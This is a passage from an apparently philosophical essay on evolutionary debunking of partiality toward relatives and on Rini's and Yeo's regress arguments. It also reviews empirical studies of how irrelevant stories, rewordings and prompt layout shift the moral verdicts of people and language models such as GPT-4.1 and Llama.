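| Reason independently supports it. | Many people think that reason supports partiality. |
| We may rely on firm moral convictions when we answer a debunker. | The conviction that family matters is also firm. |
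| Moral truths depend on our attitudes. | Our attitudes favour our families. |

De Lazari-Radek and Singer answered in a 2014 book that evolution had no need to give us the belief that pain is bad, because pain already motivates us to avoid it. Jaquet (2018), in *Evolution and utilitarianism*, objects that the same is true of the belief that incest is wrong, since most people find incest disgusting whatever they believe about it. Yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer use that belief as an example of one that evolution discredits. The belief that pain is bad could also be a by-product. If selection gave us an aversion to pain, and the aversion gave us the belief, the belief still has an origin unconnected with its truth.

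Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, suggests that perhaps injuries didn't hurt our distant ancestors, but all creatures hated pain because it really is bad. Animals in which injury happened to cause pain would then have avoided injury and survived. Bramble admits that the hatred of pain and its link with injury might instead have evolved together, which would discredit the belief that pain is bad. He finds this implausible because pain feels as though it deserves to be hated, and not merely like something we want to stop. But if how pain seems can save that belief, a sister can defend her belief that her brother's danger deserves more of her concern than a stranger's in the same way, because that may also seem true to her.

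Jaquet makes the more promising proposal that the two beliefs are about different kinds of fact. Pain is bad for us because we dislike it, so it doesn't matter that evolution produced the dislike. Universal benevolence is true whatever anyone's attitudes are, and we know it through reason. This would let de Lazari-Radek and Singer keep the belief that pain is bad without also keeping partiality. But a partialist can ask why only wellbeing should depend on attitudes. Perhaps a woman has a special reason to save her brother because she values him, in which case the origin of her attachment doesn't matter either. To reject that suggestion, Jaquet would need an argument about what morality is like, which evolutionary biology would not supply.

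### Rini's regress

The philosopher Regina Rini argued in 2016 that this need for moral assumptions leads to a regress. Anyone who claims that a psychological process fails to track moral truth must assume something about that truth. "We cannot say this without making some moral judgments ourselves," she writes, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Debunking Arguments*. Those judgements also have causes, which we can investigate and criticise in turn.

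Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, follows the regress through an experiment that S. M. Liao and colleagues published in 2012. In the Loop case, you can divert a trolley from five people onto a side track with one person on it. The side track leads back to the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person were not there to stop it. People judged this case differently depending on whether they read it first or after another trolley case. A debunker could argue:

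1. Order affects people's verdicts on the Loop case, and not because they learn anything from the earlier case.
2. A process that order affects in this way doesn't track moral truth.
3. So we shouldn't trust verdicts on the Loop case.

Rini thinks that the second premise is a generalisation from judgements about particular acts. We accept it because we would refuse to say, for example, that a false promise is wrong if we read about it first but permissible if we read about it second. But if verdicts on the Loop case are unreliable, similar moral judgements may be unreliable too, including those that support the premise. The debunker then has to show that the judgements behind the premise come from a process that tracks moral truth. She needs further moral judgements to show this, and those need the same check, so she never reaches one she can take for granted.

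### Where Yeo stops it

Yeo first points out that some debunking arguments need no moral judgements at this stage because they expose mistakes about non-moral facts. Elizabeth O'Neill, for example, distrusts moral judgements based on sympathy because sympathy is a poor guide to who is in pain. People attribute less pain to members of other groups than to their own, and they express sympathy for robots.

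A designer could use this on the promise case. Suppose judges assume that a brother's illness is more serious than a stranger's, and that the gap falls from 30 points to 22 when they read the same diagnosis for both. Then 8 points came from a factual mistake, and she can remove them without taking a view about families. This is as close as causal evidence comes to an independent test. It works because the judges already care about how ill the passenger is. It can't show that the other 22 points are a mistake.

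For order effects, Yeo argues that the second premise, that moral truth doesn't depend on reading order, may be part of the concept of morality rather than a generalisation. People who believe that only pleasure is valuable become less confident of this when they imagine a machine that would give them pleasant but illusory experiences. But when verdicts vary with reading order, we reject one of the verdicts, and nobody becomes less confident in the premise.

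Rini compares the debunker to someone testing whether a cat can recognise spiders, who apparently has to recognise spiders herself. In Yeo's version of the example, one box holds a spider, another holds a ball of dust, and only the cat can see inside. If the cat always pounces when it thinks it sees a spider, and pounces on each box half the time, it is right only half the time, whichever box holds the spider. The observer can work this out without knowing which box that is, as long as she knows that the spider and the dust never change places.

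That condition distinguishes reading order from kinship, because hardly anyone doubts that the right verdicts stay the same when only the reading order changes. But the two sides disagree about whether the right verdict changes when the passenger is a stranger instead of a brother. A designer who assumes that it stays the same has assumed that kinship is irrelevant, which the test was supposed to establish.

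Yeo also denies that the regress has to start. The debunker can rely on judgements that lack the flaw she criticises, since another experiment from 2012 found that order doesn't change verdicts about pushing someone in front of a trolley. Rini might reply that those verdicts could have some other flaw. Yeo answers that nobody has to rule out every possible error before making an argument, and that a reason to distrust one kind of judgement applies to others only if they are likely to share its flaw.

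### Where the regress is only harmless

Even if the regress does start, Yeo argues, it usually weakens the argument without destroying it. Suppose the debunker's justification for her moral premise rises by x. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe what follows. D is how strongly this reduces trust in the verdicts she attacks, S is how far that distrust spreads to the judgements behind her premise, and B is how much the premise depends on those judgements. The increase that remains is

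x − x·D·S·B.

With x = 0.1, D = 0.5, S = 0.7 and B = 1, the increase falls by 0.035 to 0.065. It would fall to zero only if D, S and B were all 1. Yeo counts one trip round the loop. A second trip partly reverses the first, because a weaker premise does less damage to the verdicts and so to its own support. If we continue indefinitely, the increase settles at x/(1 + D·S·B), or about 0.074 here.

This doesn't answer Rini's complaint that the debunker never obtains suitable grounds, because the calculation starts from a premise that already has some justification. Yeo's better reply is that the same complaint would apply to eyesight. An optometrist relies on her own vision to test a patient's, and we could ask who tested hers, and so on. We still let optometrists work, because it is worth making our judgements consistent with one another and with the evidence.

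So Yeo stops the regress for order effects, and elsewhere shows that it is no special problem for debunkers. But in both cases the debunker still needs some view about what morality is like. Yeo proposes that debunking succeeds when we have more justification for the judgements we rely on than for the ones we attack, and enough of it in absolute terms. This condition, like the similar one Kumar and May set, is easy to meet for reading order and much harder to meet for kinship.

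### Towards the truth or away from it

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, raises a problem for global arguments that also affects selective ones. She asks which principle about evidence a debunker relies on. The more plausible of two candidates is that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it is mistaken. The other, that we should give up any belief we have no independent reason to think true, is too strong. We can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on some of them, so this principle would require us to give up our beliefs about the physical world, including the theory of evolution.

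A debunker who uses the second principle has to show that the beliefs evolution favoured differ from the true ones. If she sets aside every moral belief, she has nothing to compare the favoured beliefs with. In Vavova's example, suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful, and we say that evolution misled us here because we already believe that racial discrimination is wrong. If the debunker lets us keep beliefs like that one, we can also keep the belief that pain is bad and survival good, and then evolution seems to have led us towards some moral truths.

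The same holds for kinship. Natural selection made people care for their relatives, which led them towards a truth if family ties are moral reasons and away from one if they aren't. People on both sides of that question can agree on all of the biology.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that we can sometimes know we are unreliable about a subject without knowing anything about it. If you discovered that aliens chose your moral instincts by a process like roulette, you should stop trusting those instincts, even if you suspended judgement about every moral question. If you answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, you should expect about five of your answers to be right, whatever the questions were. Koon thinks the evolution of morality is enough like roulette to support a similar conclusion.

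This is a good objection to the claim that nobody can detect unreliability without moral assumptions. But someone who learns that about five of her ten answers are right doesn't learn which five. Koon concludes that we should abandon all our moral beliefs if moral truths are independent of our minds, which gives a designer no more reason to exclude kinship than to exclude urgency. To single out kinship, she would have to show that chance shaped people's concern for relatives more than their other moral concerns, but concern for relatives is among the instincts that natural selection explains best.

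### What there would be to discover

Whether causes can reveal that a factor is irrelevant also depends on what moral facts are.

| What moral facts are | How someone could discover that kinship is irrelevant | What she must assume first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural facts, e.g. about wellbeing or cooperation | Measure whether counting it makes a difference to those facts | That these are the moral facts |
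| Facts about our attitudes | Find out whether people would still count it after reflection | Whose attitudes matter, and what counts as reflection |
| Facts independent of both | Show that a process which leads to moral truth would not favour it | Which processes lead to moral truth |

Suppose the right rule is, by definition, the one that produces the most total wellbeing. A researcher could then compare hospitals that let doctors treat their own relatives first with hospitals that don't. If the first group saved 5 more relatives a year but 8 fewer strangers, and the patients were otherwise alike, the permission would be wrong in hospitals. In a village without public services, the same kind of research might favour a rule that families come first, because people can then count on somebody to help them. Either result would be a real discovery. But a total counts a brother's wellbeing the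 same as a stranger's, so the definition already assumes that kinship doesn't matter in itself. The research can only show whether favouring relatives increases total wellbeing.

The answer could be different if moral facts were facts about what helps people cooperate. Koon sees an emerging consensus that moral thinking is largely an adaptation for cooperation. If it is, our evolutionary history would be some evidence that our moral judgements are roughly right. That would include our partiality towards family, if family loyalty holds groups together. Someone would still have to say which groups matter, since loyalty among brothers can also help them rob their neighbours.

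If moral facts depend on our attitudes, an unflattering origin doesn't by itself count against a moral belief. Vavova notes that people who hold this view needn't worry about where our values came from, because those values determine what is valuable. A judge who hears about Haldane's arithmetic may decide that she has no special duty to a half-brother she has never met, or she may care about him as much as before. On this view, either response could settle what is right by her standards if it survives reflection. Showing judges their own inconsistencies would then be a way of discovering moral facts, though a designer would still need to decide what to do when the judges disagree.

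The designer might try to avoid that by asking what an ideal observer, someone rational and fully informed, would approve of. Jaquet points out that such an observer would have utilitarian attitudes only if we also made her impartial. A rational, fully informed woman might still put her brother first. If the designer makes the observer impartial, she has excluded kinship before asking the observer anything.

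The third account includes robust moral realism, on which moral truths are objective and can't be reduced to natural facts. Baras (2020) argues that this view, combined with the theses that usually accompany it, is more exposed to debunking than other accounts of morality, including other kinds of realism. But because the view leaves the widest gap between what causes a belief and whether the belief is true, a debunker needs a further premise to connect them. This makes it less suited to a causal test than it might seem, given that it leaves the most room for our beliefs to be wrong.

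De Lazari-Radek and Singer connect a judgement's causes to its truth by assuming that reason leads to moral truth and natural selection doesn't, which counts against partiality. Other realists start from a moral claim, for instance that wellbeing is good. Since selection made people care about wellbeing, they infer that selection led us roughly in the right direction. A partialist can add the claim that family ties matter and infer that selection also led her roughly in the right direction when it made her care about her brother. If geneticists found a gene that makes people favour their brothers, each side could accept the discovery and keep its premise.

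## How much the undisputed influences change moral verdicts

A designer who can't settle the dispute about kinship might remove only the influences that nobody defends, such as the order in which judges read the cases. This cautious policy will change her model's verdicts only if those influences are strong, and Kumar and May give a reason to expect that they aren't.

### The debunker's dilemma

What Kumar and May call the debunker's dilemma applies to debunkers who attack a large class of moral beliefs at once. Such a debunker needs an influence that is both defective and a main basis for the beliefs, and Kumar and May argue that she will usually find only one or the other. Influences that everyone agrees are distorting tend to have little effect on what people believe, and those with a large effect tend to be ones a sensible person could defend.

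Disgust at a foul smell in the room has nothing to do with the act being judged, and it hardly changes the verdict. Disgust at the act itself may change the verdict much more, but Kumar and May think people learn what to be disgusted by, so this reaction can carry information about the act, such as that somebody cheated.

They explain the trade-off by pointing out that moral beliefs have many causes, some respectable and some not, so one bad cause is unlikely to account for most of a large and varied class of beliefs. They generalise from psychological research and allow that there could be exceptions. They also exempt arguments about a narrow pair of cases. A designer who removes one factor at a time is closer to the exempt arguments, but if she removes only factors that nobody defends, those factors may have little influence.

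Two well-known results look like exceptions. One is that personal force has a large effect on verdicts about the footbridge case. Kumar and May answer that force has this effect only in combination with other features, such as an intention to harm. A deliberate bodily attack resembles what lawyers call battery, and is not obviously irrelevant to a moral verdict.

The other apparent exception is the study in which parole judges granted far fewer applications just before a meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the hearings were not in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, and they were less likely to get parole anyway. So hunger may not explain the whole drop.

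### Order, wording and disgust in people

Kumar and May rely on a 2016 meta-analysis by Joanna Demaree-Cotton for the effect of order and wording. She found that roughly 80 per cent of people's moral judgements stayed the same when the order or wording changed. She left out studies that had found no effect, so the figure for all studies would be higher.

The 80 per cent figure concerns whether a judgement changes, not how strongly someone holds it. Kumar and May treat an influence that changes about 20 per cent of judgements as minor because they are asking whether it is the main basis for a belief. A designer might not consider it minor, since an influence that changed one verdict in five would be two-thirds as large as the 30-point gap between the brother and the stranger.

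A newer estimate covers one kind of framing, which describes the same outcome as either lives saved or lives lost. In 2021, Kelsey McDonald, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues combined 146 experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.50. The value d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary within a group. The effect fell to 0.22 after the researchers corrected for journals' tendency to publish experiments that find an effect.

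The same influence can have a negligible effect on verdicts in clear cases and a noticeable effect in hard ones. Suppose that people approve once their inclination to do so passes a threshold, that these inclinations follow a bell curve, and that a favourable wording raises everyone's inclination by 0.22 standard deviations. Approval would then rise from about 46 to 54 per cent in a case that divides people evenly, but only from about 94 to 96 per cent in a case where about 95 per cent approve.

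The effect of incidental disgust is smaller still. In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 experiments that exposed people to something disgusting, such as a bad smell, before or while they made moral judgements. The average effect was d = 0.11, and it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias. Kumar and May add that even a significant effect in this research rarely changes people's verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 100, a disgusted group might rate an act's wrongness at 15 and a control group at 5, but both groups would still think the act was more or less fine. One well-known experiment found that people judged acts more harshly after a bitter drink, but a 2020 replication with 1,137 participants across 11 samples found no reliable effect.

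So for people, the first half of the dilemma looks right for disgust and for clear cases. Kumar and May know of no experiment in which order or wording changed whether people condemn someone for deliberately poisoning a co-worker. Whether the harm was intentional or accidental does change such a verdict dramatically, and almost everyone thinks this matters.

Hard cases are different, and expertise doesn't seem to help. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order of cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. That is a problem for a designer who hopes to correct verdicts on cases by asking experts what is relevant. In a second study, in 2015, the effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew the problem well or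 had a settled opinion on it. Making people wait and think about different versions of the case didn't reduce the effects either.

A model can't respond to some of the influences on judges, because it is given the description of a case but not the smell of the room or the question the judge answered before. If these vary at random, they add noise to the labels, and an invariance constraint can't remove that noise because the influences never appear in the input. Wording does appear in the input, and a model can also respond to irrelevant features of a prompt that no judge saw. Its sensitivity therefore has to be tested separately from that of judges.

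### What an unrelated story does to a model

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* used 30 short stories and 30 images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. In the main test, a model read a story, then the word "Later", then a case in which it had to choose between two actions. The right choice was clear in 687 of the cases, such as one about whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim. The other 680 were real dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.

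They scored a model by the probability it gave to the action that followed a common moral rule, as a share of the probability it gave to the two actions together. These are the averages for the clear cases:

| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
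| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline result, a shift of over 30 per cent, comes from the Llama model, which has only 3 billion parameters. The averages in the table show a drop of just under 30 points. A neutral story, such as one about someone brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, accounts for about 20 of those points.

The researchers presented every pair of actions in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50 per cent. In the dilemmas, the Llama model fell from 56.1 to 51.2 per cent after an unpleasant story. That drop is towards 50, as one would expect if a long, unrelated text made the answers more random, so it is doubtful that the unpleasant stories simply gave the model worse values. The Qwen model fits a mood effect better, since its score rose slightly after pleasant stories and fell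 by about 12 points after unpleasant ones.

GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, changed much less. An unpleasant story lowered its score by about one point in the clear cases, a small but statistically significant drop, and made no significant difference in the dilemmas. Adding a story also made no significant difference to its verdicts on 250 long posts about personal conflicts.

GPT-4.1 was less steady on 500 short questions about whether an everyday act was wrong. After unpleasant stories, the probability of "It's good" fell from 34.9 to 28.6 per cent. The probability of "It's wrong" rose from 29.0 per cent to 32.8 after unpleasant stories and to 35.5 after neutral ones. The paper's main text describes GPT-4.1 as an exception to the general pattern here, but all three changes are significant in its detailed results. The changes don't follow the mood of the story, so they are an exception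 to the predicted direction more than to the finding that stories affect verdicts.

The researchers also told the models to ignore morally irrelevant context. In the clear cases, this reduced the Qwen model's drop after unpleasant stories from 11.9 points to 1.8, but slightly increased the Llama model's drop. Letting the Qwen model reason before it answered reduced its drop from 7.4 points to 1.2 in a smaller set of 50 cases.

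### Rewritten posts and rearranged prompts

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses longer and more realistic cases, 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault, or said they needed more information. In a separate test, the researchers left the posts unchanged and rearranged the prompt.

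| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail of the post | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| The explanation comes before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system message | 22.5% |

The system message is a separate part of the prompt in which developers give a model its standing instructions.

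Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the effect of trivial edits as mostly noise. When they ran the same unedited post three times, the three verdicts failed to match 8.3 per cent of the time, ranging from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3. This comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs have more chances to produce an odd verdict than the single run on each edited post. If a model gives a second verdict with probability p, three runs fail to match with probability

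3p(1 − p),

which is close to 3p when p is small, whereas a single new run departs from the usual verdict with a probability close to p. When the model is evenly split, the two probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5. So noise alone should have changed about 3 to 5.5 per cent of the verdicts, and the trivial edits probably had a small effect of their own.

The larger effect of point of view is harder to classify. Retelling a post in the third person leaves the events unchanged, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that it can subtly alter how intentional an act seems or how close the people seem to each other, and these can matter morally. The retold posts also came with a differently worded question, which may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

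Moving the instructions is a cleaner test, since no moral theory makes guilt depend on where they appear in a prompt. It changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 per cent of Claude's. Those rates come from only 100 posts, chosen so that the four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blame the other person, and those verdicts changed least. The rates for ordinary posts would therefore probably be lower, but the designer would still find a large influence that nobody defends.

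Asking for the explanation first is slightly different, because someone could argue that a judge decides better after giving reasons. But four models built to reason at length still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers rearranged the prompt, on a larger sample that also included rewritten posts.

### Newer models

All of these models are now old. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* tests eight more recent ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers generated 1,000 cases, called MORPH-1K, and asked each model to list the morally relevant features of every case. They then repeated the request with distracting material, including the 30 stories from the distractors study, extra details within the case, and unrelated chat histories.

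To compare two lists, they converted each feature into numbers that represent its meaning, matched it with the most similar feature on the other list, and averaged the similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every feature had an exact match. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the distractions didn't make the models describe a different problem. A much smaller and older model, with half a billion parameters, scored near or below 0.61 in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect a failure.

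This is only mildly encouraging, because scoring higher than lists for unrelated cases is a low bar. A better comparison would be two lists that the same model produced for the same case without the distraction. The average can also hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the case without the distraction. With the distraction, it repeats nine of them, each with a similarity of 0.9, but omits the tenth, whose best match scores 0.6. The average is 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages, but if the missing feature was that the patient had refused the operation, the verdict could be the opposite.

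The researchers did not ask for verdicts, so their results can't be compared directly with the changes in GPT-4.1's verdicts. A model might list the same features after reading an unpleasant story but weigh them differently. Still, the eight models' results show that the Llama model's collapse in clear cases is a poor guide to what larger and newer models do.

### How the researchers chose what was irrelevant

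Researchers have to decide what is irrelevant before they can measure its effect. In the distractors study, they removed stories about extreme events, such as the death of a family member, because these could plausibly excuse someone from their usual duties. They also removed stories that taught a moral lesson. But they kept a story in which a drunk man at a railway station grabs the reader's sleeve. Someone might think that a person shaken by this deserves a little more understanding if she ignores a stranger's request later that day. The researchers call moral irrelevance "highly subjective and contextual".

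For the trivial edits, van Nuenen and Sachdeva told the rewriting model to change one "morally irrelevant detail", such as the weather or the time of day, and to leave relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. For a different edit, it had to remove a nonessential sentence. In a post about body image, it removed the sentence that gave the narrator's height, age and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. That sentence may have been relevant to the quarrel. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 per cent and the other in 8 per cent.

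For MORPH-1K, the researchers used a partly automatic check. They accepted an added detail only if it lowered the proportion of morally loaded words in the text, according to a dictionary that scores words for moral content. This check takes little effort and catches obvious mistakes, but it can miss morally relevant facts stated in neutral words. For example, "He is her brother" contains no word of praise or blame, yet it could change the verdict on a broken promise. The researchers then added details that might matter in other circumstances, and two experts who read 30 of the results agreed almost completely that these additions were irrelevant.

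Almost no moral theory would object to most of these exclusions. None of the three studies treats kinship as a distraction, and two took steps to avoid changing it. This makes their results more credible as evidence about undisputed influences, but it also means they offer no comparison with disputed ones. For example, they don't show whether GPT-4.1 responds more to a change in kinship or to a change in the weather.

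The remarks that favour or blame the narrator come closest to a disputed influence. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. The rewriting model replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", which was meant to make him look better, but three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. One could argue that his lack of doubt reveals something about how he treated her, or that the remark should not count because it came after the events. Across all posts, such remarks changed only about 3 per cent more of the verdicts than trivial edits did.

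### Whether the dilemma holds for models

For large models, the dilemma seems to hold for the content of a case. Irrelevant details and unrelated stories usually move their verdicts by a few points, so making such a model ignore a detail like the weather would change little. Retelling the story from another point of view moves verdicts much more, but the new point of view may carry moral information.

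Undisputed influences can change moral verdicts a lot when the model is small or when the influence is how the question is presented. The Llama model lost about 20 points in clear cases after reading about a hairdo, and GPT-4.1 changed more than a third of its verdicts on a balanced sample when the instructions were moved. Kumar and May's explanation gives no reason to expect smaller effects here, because it relies on the many causes of human moral beliefs and on how people learn emotional reactions that track harm and cheating. A language model can be sensitive to a prompt's layout for reasons that don't apply to people.

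So a designer who limits herself to undisputed factors may have more to do than the research on people suggests. She could train the model to give the same verdict wherever the instructions appear, and justify this without any view about families or numbers. But she would still need a reason to prefer one of the conflicting verdicts.

She should be more careful with wording, because some models have had the opposite fault of reacting too little to it. In an earlier test, older models rated a campaign to free rightly convicted prisoners as about as moral as a campaign to free wrongly convicted ones. The two descriptions differ by one word, so these ratings would have passed a test that rewards stable answers to small edits. If she generates twins by swapping words automatically and trains the model to treat each pair alike, she has to make sure she never pairs "rightly" with "wrongly".
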